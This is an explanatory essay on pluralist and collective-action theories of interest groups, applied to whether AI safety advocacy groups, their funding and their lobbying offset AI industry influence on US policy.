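# Interest group pluralism and whether AI safety advocacy counterbalances industry lobbying

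## How competition among groups is supposed to produce balanced policy

Interest group pluralism is the theory that power in a democracy lies with many competing groups, and that their competition keeps any one of them from dominating policy. An interest group is an organisation that tries to influence government policy without seeking to govern. American AI policy is a current example of such competition. AI companies lobby over the rules that will apply to them. AI safety groups, which want rules against severe harms from advanced AI, lobby against the companies, as do consumer, labour, civil-rights, child-safety and environmental organisations with their own aims. Observers disagree about whether these groups offset the companies' influence.

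### Factions, disturbances and restraints

James Madison made an early version of this argument in *Federalist* No. 10 (1787), before it was called pluralism. He held that people who are free to disagree will form factions, most durably over property, and that no government can prevent this without destroying liberty. He proposed a large republic, which would contain so many factions that an oppressive majority would have trouble forming. He worried less about minority factions because he expected the majority to outvote them, but that check is weak against a lobby working on a subject few voters follow.

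David Truman, an American political scientist, gave the theory a mechanism in *The Governmental Process* (1951). *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (Walker, 1983) describes the sequence. Some economic or political change, a "disturbance", upsets people's lives. They begin to deal with one another more, notice that they share an interest and, if they care enough, found an association to represent them. The new association may disturb other people, who organise in turn. Waves of organising follow until the groups settle into a new equilibrium, which lasts until the next disturbance.

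Suppose publishers start using AI systems in place of illustrators. The illustrators form an association and ask the legislature to make AI developers pay for the drawings they train on. Developers that never needed a copyright lobbyist now hire one, and universities that train models for research ask for an exemption. The legislature passes a licensing rule that includes the exemption. This outcome is an equilibrium only in the sense that no group finds it worthwhile to reopen the matter. Some groups may still be unhappy with the rule, and the illustrators are not guaranteed a good price.

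Smith's *Pluralism and the Paradox of the State* compares the reasoning to an argument about markets. If one group gains a monopoly of power, others enter to undercut it. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith wrote similarly of "countervailing" powers in 1952. But a market only works this way if newcomers have the means to enter, and the economist Mancur Olson later argued that large groups often lack them, because each person who would benefit has reason to let others contribute instead.

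Truman expected a strong group to be held back by its own members as well as its opponents, because most members belong to several groups at once. A member of a builders' union who lives next to the site of a planned data centre, for example, may leave if the union campaigns too hard for the construction jobs. Truman took the idea of overlapping membership from an earlier theorist, Arthur Bentley, and according to *Neo-Pluralism* (Manley, 1983), he used it against the Marxist assumption that class interests come first. If people's loyalties cross class lines, compromise is more likely than a fight between two camps. This restraint should work better on voluntary associations, whose members can leave, than on corporations, whose employees may disagree with the company's lobbying but seldom get a vote on it.

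People who have not organised are a further restraint. Truman used the term "potential group" for people who share an interest and might organise if something threatened it. A legislator who expects parents to revolt over a bill may drop it before any parents' association exists. Pluralists can therefore count unorganised people as having some influence. This is probably the most contested part of the theory, since it depends on politicians believing in a revolt that may never come. If organising is as hard as Olson argued, an experienced legislator may learn to discount the threat.

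Truman's widest potential group was everyone who accepts the "rules of the game": honest elections, officials who hear people out, and laws that bind the powerful too. A lobby that bribes or intimidates people risks rousing this group against it, an effect Truman called a "balance wheel". But this effect restrains a lobby's methods much more than its aims. A lobby can follow every rule and still win nearly everything it asks for, particularly if nobody lobbies against it. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider thought this was the normal case, because the people who lobby come disproportionately from business.

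### Who prevailed in New Haven

Truman's account explains why a balance might form, but showing whether one exists in a particular place takes evidence. The best-known attempt to provide it is Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl asked who actually governs where nearly every adult may vote but wealth, knowledge, social position and access to officials are unequal. In 1957 New Haven's fifty largest property owners, most of them corporations, made up fewer than one in 1,600 taxpayers but held nearly a third of the assessed value of all property in the city.

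Other researchers had concluded that a business elite ran cities like this from behind the scenes. The sociologist Floyd Hunter had said so of Atlanta in 1953, relying heavily on informants' opinions about who was powerful. Dahl thought reputation was poor evidence. In his view, as Smith summarises it, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do, so the way to find power is to watch decisions. He and his assistants chose three areas (urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations) and reconstructed what had happened in each from interviews and other records. Then they identified who had successfully proposed or blocked a policy.

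Only a few people had much direct influence of this kind in each area, and they were mostly different people from area to area. None of the fifty prominent citizens interviewed for *Who Governs?* hinted at a secret group behind them. Before 1953, separate sets of leaders ran their own areas and mostly left each other alone. Under Mayor Richard Lee, power moved towards the mayor's office, which held together what Dahl called a "grand coalition of coalitions". The political parties fought each other throughout. Ordinary citizens rarely started or blocked policies, but Dahl thought most of them had moderate indirect influence because elected leaders kept considering what voters would accept.

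Dahl's explanation was that New Haven's inequalities had become "noncumulative". Before 1840, a small patrician class had the money, the education, the churches and the public offices. Industrialists then took over much of the wealth. Later, politicians from immigrant families, with modest social standing, used their popularity with voters to win office and gain control of city jobs. Stone (2009), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, describes this as modernisation separating political activity from both social rank and business leadership. By the 1950s, a person short of one resource often had another. Dahl deliberately called the result "dispersed inequalities", because resources were still unequal.

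Dahl did not claim that resources were equal, that every outcome was fair, or that business had no influence. He wrote that New Haven was still "a long way" from political equality, and that industrial society had spread inequality around without removing it. Smith notes that both Dahl and Truman accepted that business had a favoured position. Dahl later went further. Manley quotes a 1976 essay in which Dahl and the economist Charles Lindblom called it a serious error to describe the American system as competition among interest groups without allowing for the privileged position of businessmen. Anyone applying pluralism to AI companies has to account for this concession by one of its founders.

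The sociologist Domhoff challenged the New Haven findings in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?* Dahl had compared 231 "social notables", families who attended the city's debutante ball, with 238 "economic notables" and found only 24 names on both lists. Domhoff redefined the two groups, using membership of three social clubs for the upper class and shared directorships for the business community. Of 319 local directors and law partners, 56 per cent belonged to at least one of the clubs, as did 24 of the 25 board members at the city's largest bank. That is good evidence that business leaders knew one another socially, but it doesn't show that they got what they wanted from city hall. Domhoff's archival work on redevelopment is a stronger challenge to Dahl, who had credited the mayor and his aides with starting the programme and then selling it to business. Domhoff found that a Yale trustee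 had lobbied the federal government for urban renewal money and that the Chamber of Commerce fully supported the local programme. If business already wanted it, the mayor may have had little persuading to do, and a method that credits whoever visibly made the proposal would miss this.

### Issues that never reach a decision

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this kind of worry a general objection in 1962. They argued that watching decisions reveals only one face of power. The other, which they called "nondecision-making", is the ability to keep a decision from arising by using a community's values, myths and procedures to confine politics to "safe" issues. In AI policy, a committee chair might never schedule a bill, or a legislator might never draft one on developers' liability because she assumes that the companies would block it. Neither bill would reach a vote, so a researcher counting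 votes would find no conflict and no losing side.

Pluralists replied that claims about non-events are very hard to test. Endless things fail to happen in any city, and a critic can pick whichever one suits the theory and attribute it to hidden power. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, argued that the concept had never become a useful analytic tool and that the ordinary study of decisions could cover anything it was needed for. He also thought the concept conflated covert control by particular people with a general bias in a community's rules and values.

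The reply is strong when nobody ever raised the issue, because there is nothing to observe, but it is weaker when someone did. A petition, a draft bill or a request for a hearing leaves a record, so a researcher can compare what people asked for with what officials took up. AI policy has many such records, because legislators introduce many more bills than they pass. A fair count of wins and losses has to include bills that failed with little notice, because those failures are wins for companies content with the existing law.

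### The contestants in AI policy

The industry side includes developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, along with chip makers like Nvidia, cloud providers, venture capital firms and trade associations. Their interests sometimes conflict. A company that gives its models away for others to modify has more to fear from some liability rules than one that keeps control of them. Chip makers earn money from exports that some developers want Washington to restrict, and Anthropic endorsed a California safety law in 2025 that industry trade groups opposed. Civil society is at least as divided. Some AI safety groups want to halt the most advanced development, while others would settle for testing and disclosure. Unions worry about jobs and surveillance at work, civil-rights organisations about discrimination by automated systems, child-safety groups about chatbots,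 and environmental groups about the power and water that data centres use. Some of these organisations regard talk of catastrophe as a distraction from harms already happening, but they may still side with the safety groups on a particular bill for different reasons.

All of these groups can lobby, which means contacting officials, directly or through hired representatives, to influence laws, regulations or public spending. They can also try to influence who gets elected. Large sums for this go through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Much of the current fighting is over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies say one national rule would spare them from following fifty different ones. Their opponents fear that a weak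 national rule, or none, would replace the state laws they have already won. Preemption raises the stakes for both sides because a single federal law could reverse losses in several states.

### Three tests of counterbalance

Whether one side counterbalances the other depends on whether we measure resources, access or outcomes. The test for resources is whether the two sides have comparable money, staff, expertise and supporters. For access, it is whether officials meet both sides, read what both send them and hear from both before deciding. For outcomes, it is whether governments' decisions to adopt rules, or not to, move towards what each side asked for.

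Passing one of these tests does not imply passing the others, though people often treat them as interchangeable. Equal budgets would not give equal access if officials need technical information that only the companies hold. A small group can still get access if a legislator trusts its staff or already shares its concerns. Access, in turn, may bring little influence. *Who Governs?* describes "democratic ceremonials", in which leaders go through the forms of consultation over choices they have largely made. Dahl thought these ceremonies still had some effect on influence, so a seat at a hearing is worth something, though much less than a changed clause in the bill.

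Outcomes also don't show which side had more resources. A poorer side can win because voters agree with it, because the richer side has split, or because a governor wanted the law for her own reasons. In that last case the lobbying may have changed nothing, and a result that looks like balance would be a coincidence. Whether a result is a gain or a loss also depends on the law that was already in place. If a safety group asks for mandatory testing and gets a disclosure rule, the result lies between the two sides' demands. The group has gained if there was no law before, but it has lost ground if the rule replaces a stricter state law. A result between the two demands may also be bad policy, since either side may have been right.

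Dahl's version of pluralism could still hold if groups had unequal resources, because he expected them to. It would be much harder to reconcile with a record in which the same side won on most issues, year after year, and also kept the issues it feared off the agenda.

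## The free-rider problem and who pays for AI safety advocacy

Truman expected potential groups to organise once something threatened them. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that large groups usually would not, even if every member wanted the same thing and would benefit from it. He rejected earlier theorists' inference that groups pursue their shared interests because individuals pursue their own.

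### Why a shared interest may not produce a group

Olson's argument concerns collective goods, which a group cannot practically withhold from one member once another member has them. A law that makes AI-assisted cyberattacks less likely, for example, protects people whether or not they campaigned for it. Each person therefore does best if others do the campaigning, which is known as the free-rider problem.

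Mancur Olson compared a lobby to a market. Wheat farmers would all like a higher price, but a farmer who grows less wheat to raise it loses sales and barely affects the price. A farmer who pays a lobbyist to win price supports is in the same position, since he bears the cost and every other farmer shares the benefit.

Olson thought that a farmer in a large organisation would not keep paying dues for fear that others would quit if he did, because nobody notices one missing payment. He also doubted that loyalty to a cause would raise enough money, since governments can call on patriotism and still have to make people pay taxes. That comparison seems too harsh on advocacy groups, because a government needs a large share of everyone's income, while a lobby can run for years on small gifts from a few sympathisers. Olson wrote that his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic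 and religious organisations, and some AI safety groups resemble those more than they resemble a farm lobby.

His condition for when a group will get what it wants takes only a little algebra. Suppose that a collective good would be worth V_g to the whole group and V_i to one member, and that providing it costs C. The member's share of the group's gain is F = V_i/V_g. She comes out ahead by paying the entire cost herself if V_i is greater than C. Dividing both sides by V_g turns this into

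F > C/V_g

Olson presumed that the group would get the good if the condition held for even one member. The condition holds more often in small groups, because fewer people share the gain, and in groups where one member has far more at stake than the rest.

Small groups still tend to get less than they would like. The member who pays will stop once another dollar brings her less than a dollar in return, even though it may bring the others several dollars. The others already enjoy what she bought and have little reason to add to it. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Something similar happens in trade associations. Walker reports that in the 1940s about 5 per cent of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers supplied about half of its funds.

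Large groups need either compulsion or selective incentives, which are benefits that only contributors receive. A union, for example, may be able to make dues a condition of the job. Walker's example of selective incentives is a pair of linked associations for retired Americans, whose combined membership grew from about 750,000 in 1965 to 13 million in 1979. People joined for the medical insurance, tours and discounts, and in the process the associations became an important voice on policy for the elderly. Olson called this kind of lobbying power a by-product. An AI safety group would have trouble copying this method, because it is hard to think of similar benefits that people would join it to get.

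### An invented example

A hypothetical safety rule would cost each of five AI companies $200 million and benefit each of 100 million people by $20. Whichever side paid for a $10 million campaign would decide whether the rule passed.

| | Companies, if they block the rule | Citizens, if they pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 5 | 100 million |
| Gain per member (V_i) | $200 million | $20 |
| Gain to the group (V_g) | $1 billion | $2 billion |
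| Member's share (F) | 0.2 | 0.00000001 |
| Cost over total gain (C/V_g) | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Would one member pay alone? | Yes | No |

Any one of the companies would pay for the whole campaign and still be $190 million better off. No citizen would pay for it alone, although the public's total gain is twice the companies' loss. If all the citizens split the cost, each would pay ten cents. But one citizen's contribution has almost no effect on whether the rule passes, and if it does pass, she gets her $20 whether or not she contributed.

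Olson's condition assumes that people count only their own gains, so a little altruism in one very rich person is enough to change the result. By the same arithmetic, a donor who valued other people's gains at just over half a cent on the dollar would value the rule at more than $10 million, and she would pay for the whole campaign if she had the money.

### Patrons and rival groups

Walker found that American citizen groups had relied for decades on patrons, his term for the foundations, rich individuals, companies, government agencies and other associations that fund a group from outside its membership. In 1980 and 1981 he surveyed 564 national associations, leaving out unions and corporations. Among citizen groups, which anyone may join whatever their occupation, 89 per cent had started with outside money, compared with 34 per cent of groups rooted in profit-making industries.

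Most citizen groups continued to depend on outside money. In 1980 they got 36 per cent of their revenue from dues and 30 per cent from individual donors and foundations, while business groups got 77 per cent from dues. Walker warned that the 77 per cent figure overstates how broadly members supported business groups, because employers often paid the dues and the biggest firms often paid far more than the rest. Outside money is therefore a poor reason to single out AI safety groups as artificial. But because one foundation can start ten organisations, the number working on a cause is weak evidence of how many people support it.

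Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, answered Olson differently. In his model each group spends money to produce political pressure, and policy depends on the pressure from both sides. Controlling free-riding is one way for a group to produce more pressure, as *Simulating the Effects of Supply and Demand Elasticities on Political-Economic Equilibrium* (2008) explains. A group only needs to control free-riding well compared with its opponents, so a badly organised public can compete with a badly organised industry.

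In Becker's model, the public also has an advantage when a policy is wasteful. A subsidy usually costs taxpayers more than its recipients gain, and the larger this extra loss (the "deadweight cost"), the more taxpayers will fight the subsidy and the less recipients will fight for it. In the invented example, blocking the rule saves the companies $1 billion and costs the public $2 billion. But each company's share of its group's stake is 20 million times each citizen's, a far larger advantage than the public's two-to-one lead in total stakes.

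Free-riding also depends on what members know about one another. Martimort's *When Olson Meets Dahl* models two groups that offer a policymaker contributions in return for decisions. When everyone knows what each member wants, the groups form efficiently and their competition perfectly reflects members' preferences, much as pluralists hoped. When those preferences are private, members free-ride. This probably favours companies again, because a trade association can estimate what a rule would cost each member, but nobody can check how much a citizen worries about AI, so she can claim not to care and let others pay.

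The evidence for Becker's kind of competition is mixed. Ando's *Do interest groups compete?* tested it on pressure over additions to the US endangered species list. Groups responded to their own costs and benefits, but the results did not support the idea that they adjust their pressure to their opponents'. AI politics may be different. The organisers of Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, credit a surge in donations to anger at the industry's election spending. This is a fundraiser's account of donors' motives, but it matches what Truman would have predicted.

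### Where the money comes from

Foundations and rich individuals paid for most of the early AI safety groups. The largest funder has been Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another funder has been Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic in 2021, so even the philanthropic money has some connection to an AI company.

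Anthropic has since become a patron itself. On 12 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, which has affiliated super PACs. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that, by the group's own count, it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million in ten days. Anthropic's gift was a little under a quarter of that total. On 21 July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million, which raised its share to nearly 40 per cent if nobody else had given since the end of June.

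Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the first gift as support for candidates, but Anthropic said in July that both gifts were for public education and policy work, and that Public First Action could not use either to influence an election. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for the group's educational work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to one of its super PACs in the spring.

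Individual employees give too. Public First PAC, another of the affiliated super PACs, raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Much of it came from Anthropic's executives and staff, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Workers at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million. These donors used their own money to support a collective good. Under Olson's theory, people should rarely do this. But these donors are unusually well paid, and the Anthropic employees may expect their company to benefit.

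Whether safety groups' funding counterbalances the industry's depends on which figures we compare. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report, says that Leading the Future, the main industry super PAC, had raised more than $75 million. Most of it came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action had raised about as much as Leading the Future. But Axios judged safety groups to be "far behind industry fundraising", and the bank balances at the end of June support that judgment. Leading the Future had $31.5 million, while the three super PACs tied to Public First Action had about $2.1 million between them.

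Neither comparison is quite fair. The $80 million is the organisers' own figure and includes money for work other than elections. The bank balances leave out whatever the nonprofit could still transfer. Both comparisons omit the companies' lobbying budgets and the super PACs that Meta funds separately. Still, a cause that Olson would have expected to raise very little has raised tens of millions of dollars, so patrons have at least enabled safety groups to compete.

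### Whether the patrons control the message

Patrons can start a group, and they can also end it by withdrawing their funding. Walker gives the example of Students for a Democratic Society, a left-wing student organisation that depended on grants from the United Auto Workers for its community organising. When the students became too radical for the union, it stopped paying, and their staff and central office collapsed almost immediately. Patrons seldom need to go that far, because they choose groups that already agree with them. In Walker's survey, 46 per cent of the groups with government funding wanted more government intervention in society, compared with 21 per cent of those without it.

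The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI safety advocacy, describes the safety groups as a well-funded network. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of a strategy of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes Sacks complaining of the company's "agenda to backdoor" AI regulation through Democratic states like California.

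Capture could happen through ordinary compliance and rule-writing. Complying with a rule takes lawyers, auditors and paperwork, and a large company can spread those costs over more revenue than a start-up can. It can also send experts to help officials write the rule, which may then match what the company already does. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) uses Olson to argue that companies such as Google and Facebook will probably shape the technology laws meant to constrain them, because they have a concentrated interest in the details while the public's interest is diffuse. Dickinson would rather let courts apply existing law on fraud, injury and contract.

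Other scholars suspect that safety claims help companies avoid law altogether. Yew and Judge argued in 2025 that firms can use safety practices to steer officials towards voluntary standards that the firms control, and Metcalf examined the risk of capture in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* the same year. Sacks makes nearly the opposite charge, that Anthropic wants too much regulation. A company could do both by supporting rules it already meets and promoting voluntary measures in place of stricter ones. But if a critic counts both support for a law and opposition to it as evidence of capture, no company could disprove the charge.

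The details of particular laws are a better guide to whether Anthropic supports regulation to keep start-ups out of the market. 404 Media reports that SB 53, a California law Anthropic supported, requires AI companies to publish their safety protocols only if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A company trying to keep start-ups out would have little reason to want that exemption. The law fits a milder charge, that Anthropic supports rules that require little change from it, because it already publishes such documents, and that improve its reputation for responsibility. Even if that is true, the public may benefit from those rules too.

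Safety advocates reply that they also oppose their supposed sponsors. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company", that it warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and that it has weakened its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The last accusation is close to Sacks's own. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says the Center, a safety group, joined the coalition. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, say the Center led the effort, which had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

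This is good evidence against a single network that takes orders from Anthropic. The president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the chair of the Future of Life Institute, two other safety groups, also signed. Groups serving Anthropic would be unlikely to attack it just before a share sale.

It is weaker evidence that safety groups speak only for the public. In *'Not a safe AI company'*, Constantin (2026) points to signatories such as Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Some signatories run AI businesses of their own and may have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. We also can't infer much about Public First Action from the Center's independence, because Public First Action takes Anthropic's money. A better test would be whether Public First Action backs a bill that it has good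 reason to support but Anthropic opposes.

### A divided industry and the public

Even if Public First Action is entirely sincere and its budget matches Leading the Future's, much of the contest between them would still be between companies. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the technology industry, told NPR that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The two companies compete for customers, staff and investment, and disagree about how governments should regulate AI.

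The public can gain when AI developers disagree about regulation. Olson noted that competing firms often lobby together, because a tax cut or tariff for one firm takes nothing from the others. When a rule would hurt one developer more than another, that alliance breaks down, and legislators can hear a well-financed case for regulation that citizens could not have paid for. For example, Anthropic, a large company, and many safety groups opposed a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years.

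But a company funds the public's side only as far as its own interests and convictions allow. If a bill would make every developer pay for the damage its models cause, all of them might prefer a weaker bill, and no company would have a reason to fund a campaign for the stronger one. The public would then face the free-rider problem Olson described and depend on foundations and private donors. Some of those donors may have a stake in the outcome. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its share sale, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and the shares held by its employees and early investors could fund much future philanthropy. A donor whose fortune consists of Anthropic stock may sincerely want strict rules and still find it hard to fund a campaign that would halve the stock's value.

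Unions are less exposed to this problem because their members pay dues, and they can oppose every AI company at once. But they will spend those dues on jobs and working conditions before preventing catastrophes.

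## Unequal lobbying in Washington and whether it decides policy

Patrons can pay for an office and a staff, but a new safety group still has to compete for officials' attention with organisations that have lobbied for decades. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), Schattschneider argued that this kind of competition was very unequal, writing that in the pluralist heaven "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent". He called the organised lobbying groups collectively the "pressure system" and thought about 90 per cent of Americans could not get into it. Wikisum's *Schattschneider* summarises the book as saying that business groups dominated the system and that people of higher social and economic status were more likely to join voluntary associations of any kind.

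He therefore put more hope in competitive political parties, which need millions of votes, than in more lobbies. An AI safety group with a foundation grant and a staff of graduates may bring a new cause into the pressure system without making the people in it more typical of the country.

### Deference without lobbying

Lindblom thought business would keep its privileged position even if it sent no lobbyists to Washington. Governments depend on companies to invest and hire, and voters blame governments when companies stop. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarises a 1982 article in which Lindblom argued that many market reforms automatically trigger a punishment, such as unemployment or a sluggish economy. Farrelly's example is a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight. Employers could each cut jobs for their own reasons, without conspiring, and legislators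 who foresaw this would leave the wage alone.

In *Politics is no Match for Business*, Blokland sees the same privileged position in Elon Musk's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla built a factory. An American governor who hopes to attract data centres might likewise drop an AI bill before any company complains, which would be what Bachrach and Baratz called a nondecision.

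It should also depend on how easily a company can leave. A developer can build its next data centre in another state, but it can't escape a rule on models sold in California unless it stops selling them there. Governments also sometimes act against business despite the risk. The political scientist Thomas Paster asks how, if employers were so privileged, capitalist societies came to adopt social benefits and workers' participation rights, which raise labour costs and restrict employers.

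### Who hires the AI lobbyists

In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer advocacy organisation Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched lobbying disclosures filed with the House of Representatives for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. In 2025, 3,570 lobbyists reported working on at least one of these subjects, or 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332, or 11 per cent, in 2022.

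Many lobbyists work for several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Of the 6,110 pairs in 2025, 5,016 (82 per cent) served corporations or corporate trade groups and 1,094 (18 per cent) served everyone else. The US Chamber of Commerce, a general business association, hired the most lobbyists, with 91. The thirty largest clients were all companies or their trade groups.

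These numbers are a rough guide to effort. A lobbyist who raised AI once counts the same as one who worked on nothing else, and one who wrote "energy infrastructure" when she meant data centres isn't counted. The 18 per cent also includes universities and unions, so the safety groups' share must be smaller.

But much of the 82 per cent has little to do with AI developers. Software and services companies accounted for 1,448 pairs, less than a third of the corporate total. Netflix, the American Hospital Association and Intuit, which sells tax software, were among the largest clients. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system may want the developer to pay when the system makes a mistake, so its lobbyists could be closer to a safety group than to OpenAI on liability.

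Tanglis and O'Grady of Public Citizen, which campaigns for AI regulation, conclude that the surge of lobbyists has "effectively throttled" such regulation at the federal level. Their lobbyist counts can't establish that, because Congress had no broad AI law in 2020 either, when there were little more than a third as many AI lobbyists.

### What the developers spend and discuss

Lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026), more than one for every two members of Congress.

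Safety laws would affect OpenAI and Anthropic most directly, but both still spend less on lobbying than the older technology companies. The figures below come from two 2026 Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*.

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | Some subjects disclosed for April–June |
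|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | Online child safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy infrastructure |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million | – |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | Nearly $2 million | Export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, defence procurement |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million | Copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, privacy |

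Anthropic spent only $360,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it was spending more than Nvidia (Stan 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). In the third quarter Meta again spent the most in Big Tech, $5.9 million (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). The watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 23 per cent more than in the second (*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). POGO seems to include some payments that the other counts leave out, so its growth rate is more useful than a comparison of its total with the table.

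Companies have to disclose the subjects they lobbied on, but not what they asked for. Nvidia and Anthropic both listed export controls in 2026, but Nvidia wants looser limits on chip sales and Anthropic has argued for tighter ones. Even Anthropic's entry is ambiguous, because in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic itself and its models went offline. Its lobbyists met officials at the White House, Commerce and the Treasury that quarter, as well as members of both chambers of Congress. Some of those meetings may have been attempts to get the controls on Anthropic lifted.

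In the first quarter, Anthropic had also lobbied on defence procurement and "acceptable use policy", the subjects of its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models, so not all of its lobbying counts as support for safety rules. Anthropic has also given money to Public First Action, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

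### Written advice to federal agencies

Officials also take advice in writing. A federal agency that proposes a rule generally has to invite public comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Anyone may comment, and commenting costs much less than hiring a lobbyist, so this kind of access should be more equal. *Lost in Translation* (2025) describes an Australian consultation on AI in which firms sent 106 responses and nonprofits sent 65, a much narrower gap than the one among Washington lobbyists.

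In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined the evidence in such comments. They studied 40 federal proceedings on AI and kept 2,664 comments after removing mass mailings and attachments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. They used a language model to extract the citations and compared types of commenter, holding comment length constant. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, while a civil-society comment of the same length had 2.32 times as many, or about nine.

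Tran and colleagues counted trade associations separately from individual businesses. The associations had 1.67 times as many citations as the businesses and cited legal sources especially often. Some of industry's best-documented arguments therefore reached agencies under an association's name, and the gap between civil society and industry as a whole must be smaller than the figure of 2.32 suggests.

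Tran and colleagues interpret the civil-society commenters as "honest brokers", who widen officials' range of options, and the businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow it. Citation counts are weak evidence for this, because a comment may cite twenty papers that all favour the same policy, and the study did not examine how commenters used their sources. Citation counts also leave out what a company knows first-hand. If a developer tells an agency that a safety test takes six weeks and costs $2 million, it has supplied useful information without citing anyone.

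Tran and colleagues could not test whether the citations influenced policy, because many of the 40 proceedings have not led to a regulation. Research on other subjects gives reasons for doubt. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. According to Love, agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court. They also review work by Susan Webb Yackee and her colleagues, which found that agencies do respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Safety groups could therefore submit better-documented comments than businesses and still have less influence on the rules.

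### The AI Action Plan

In February 2025, the White House asked for suggestions for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and it later published 10,068 submissions. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared them with the plan, which came out that July, using topic modelling, a method that groups words that tend to appear together. Individuals wrote mostly about what AI would do to people's lives, while the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development.

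Companies may have had little to do with this. In January, before the White House asked for suggestions, President Trump signed an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Officials and companies may have agreed from the start, or companies may have written what they expected officials to like. Two letters can also cover the same topic but contain opposite requests, such as one for compulsory security tests and one against them.

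*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) also found differences among companies, calling the private sector "far from monolithic". Older suppliers of business technology tended to stress responsible use, while the leading AI developers and internet platforms wanted speed. Anthropic was an exception in advocating safety. The paper contrasts the industry with "civil society", but it counts JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and all trade associations as civil society, so the contrast is between technology companies and everyone else.

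Better evidence of influence would be a specific request that only one side made and that officials left out of one draft but added to a later one.

### Channels of capture

Lobbying and comments are only two ways for an industry to shape its own regulation. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how regulatory capture might happen. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials take up, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned academic capture, in which companies' money steers research, and nine mentioned control over the information regulators receive. Seven mentioned officials' deference to people from high-status companies, and the same number mentioned influence over the media.

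The interviewees worried mostly that capture would leave AI with weak rules or none. Their answers show what informed people suspect, but not how often capture happens. Their suspicion that companies influence policy through the information they provide is probably the most plausible, because AI changes quickly and companies know far more about their own models than officials do. Dickinson says that policymakers who recognise their ignorance turn to people with expertise, and that the dominant companies supplying it have a stake in the outcome.

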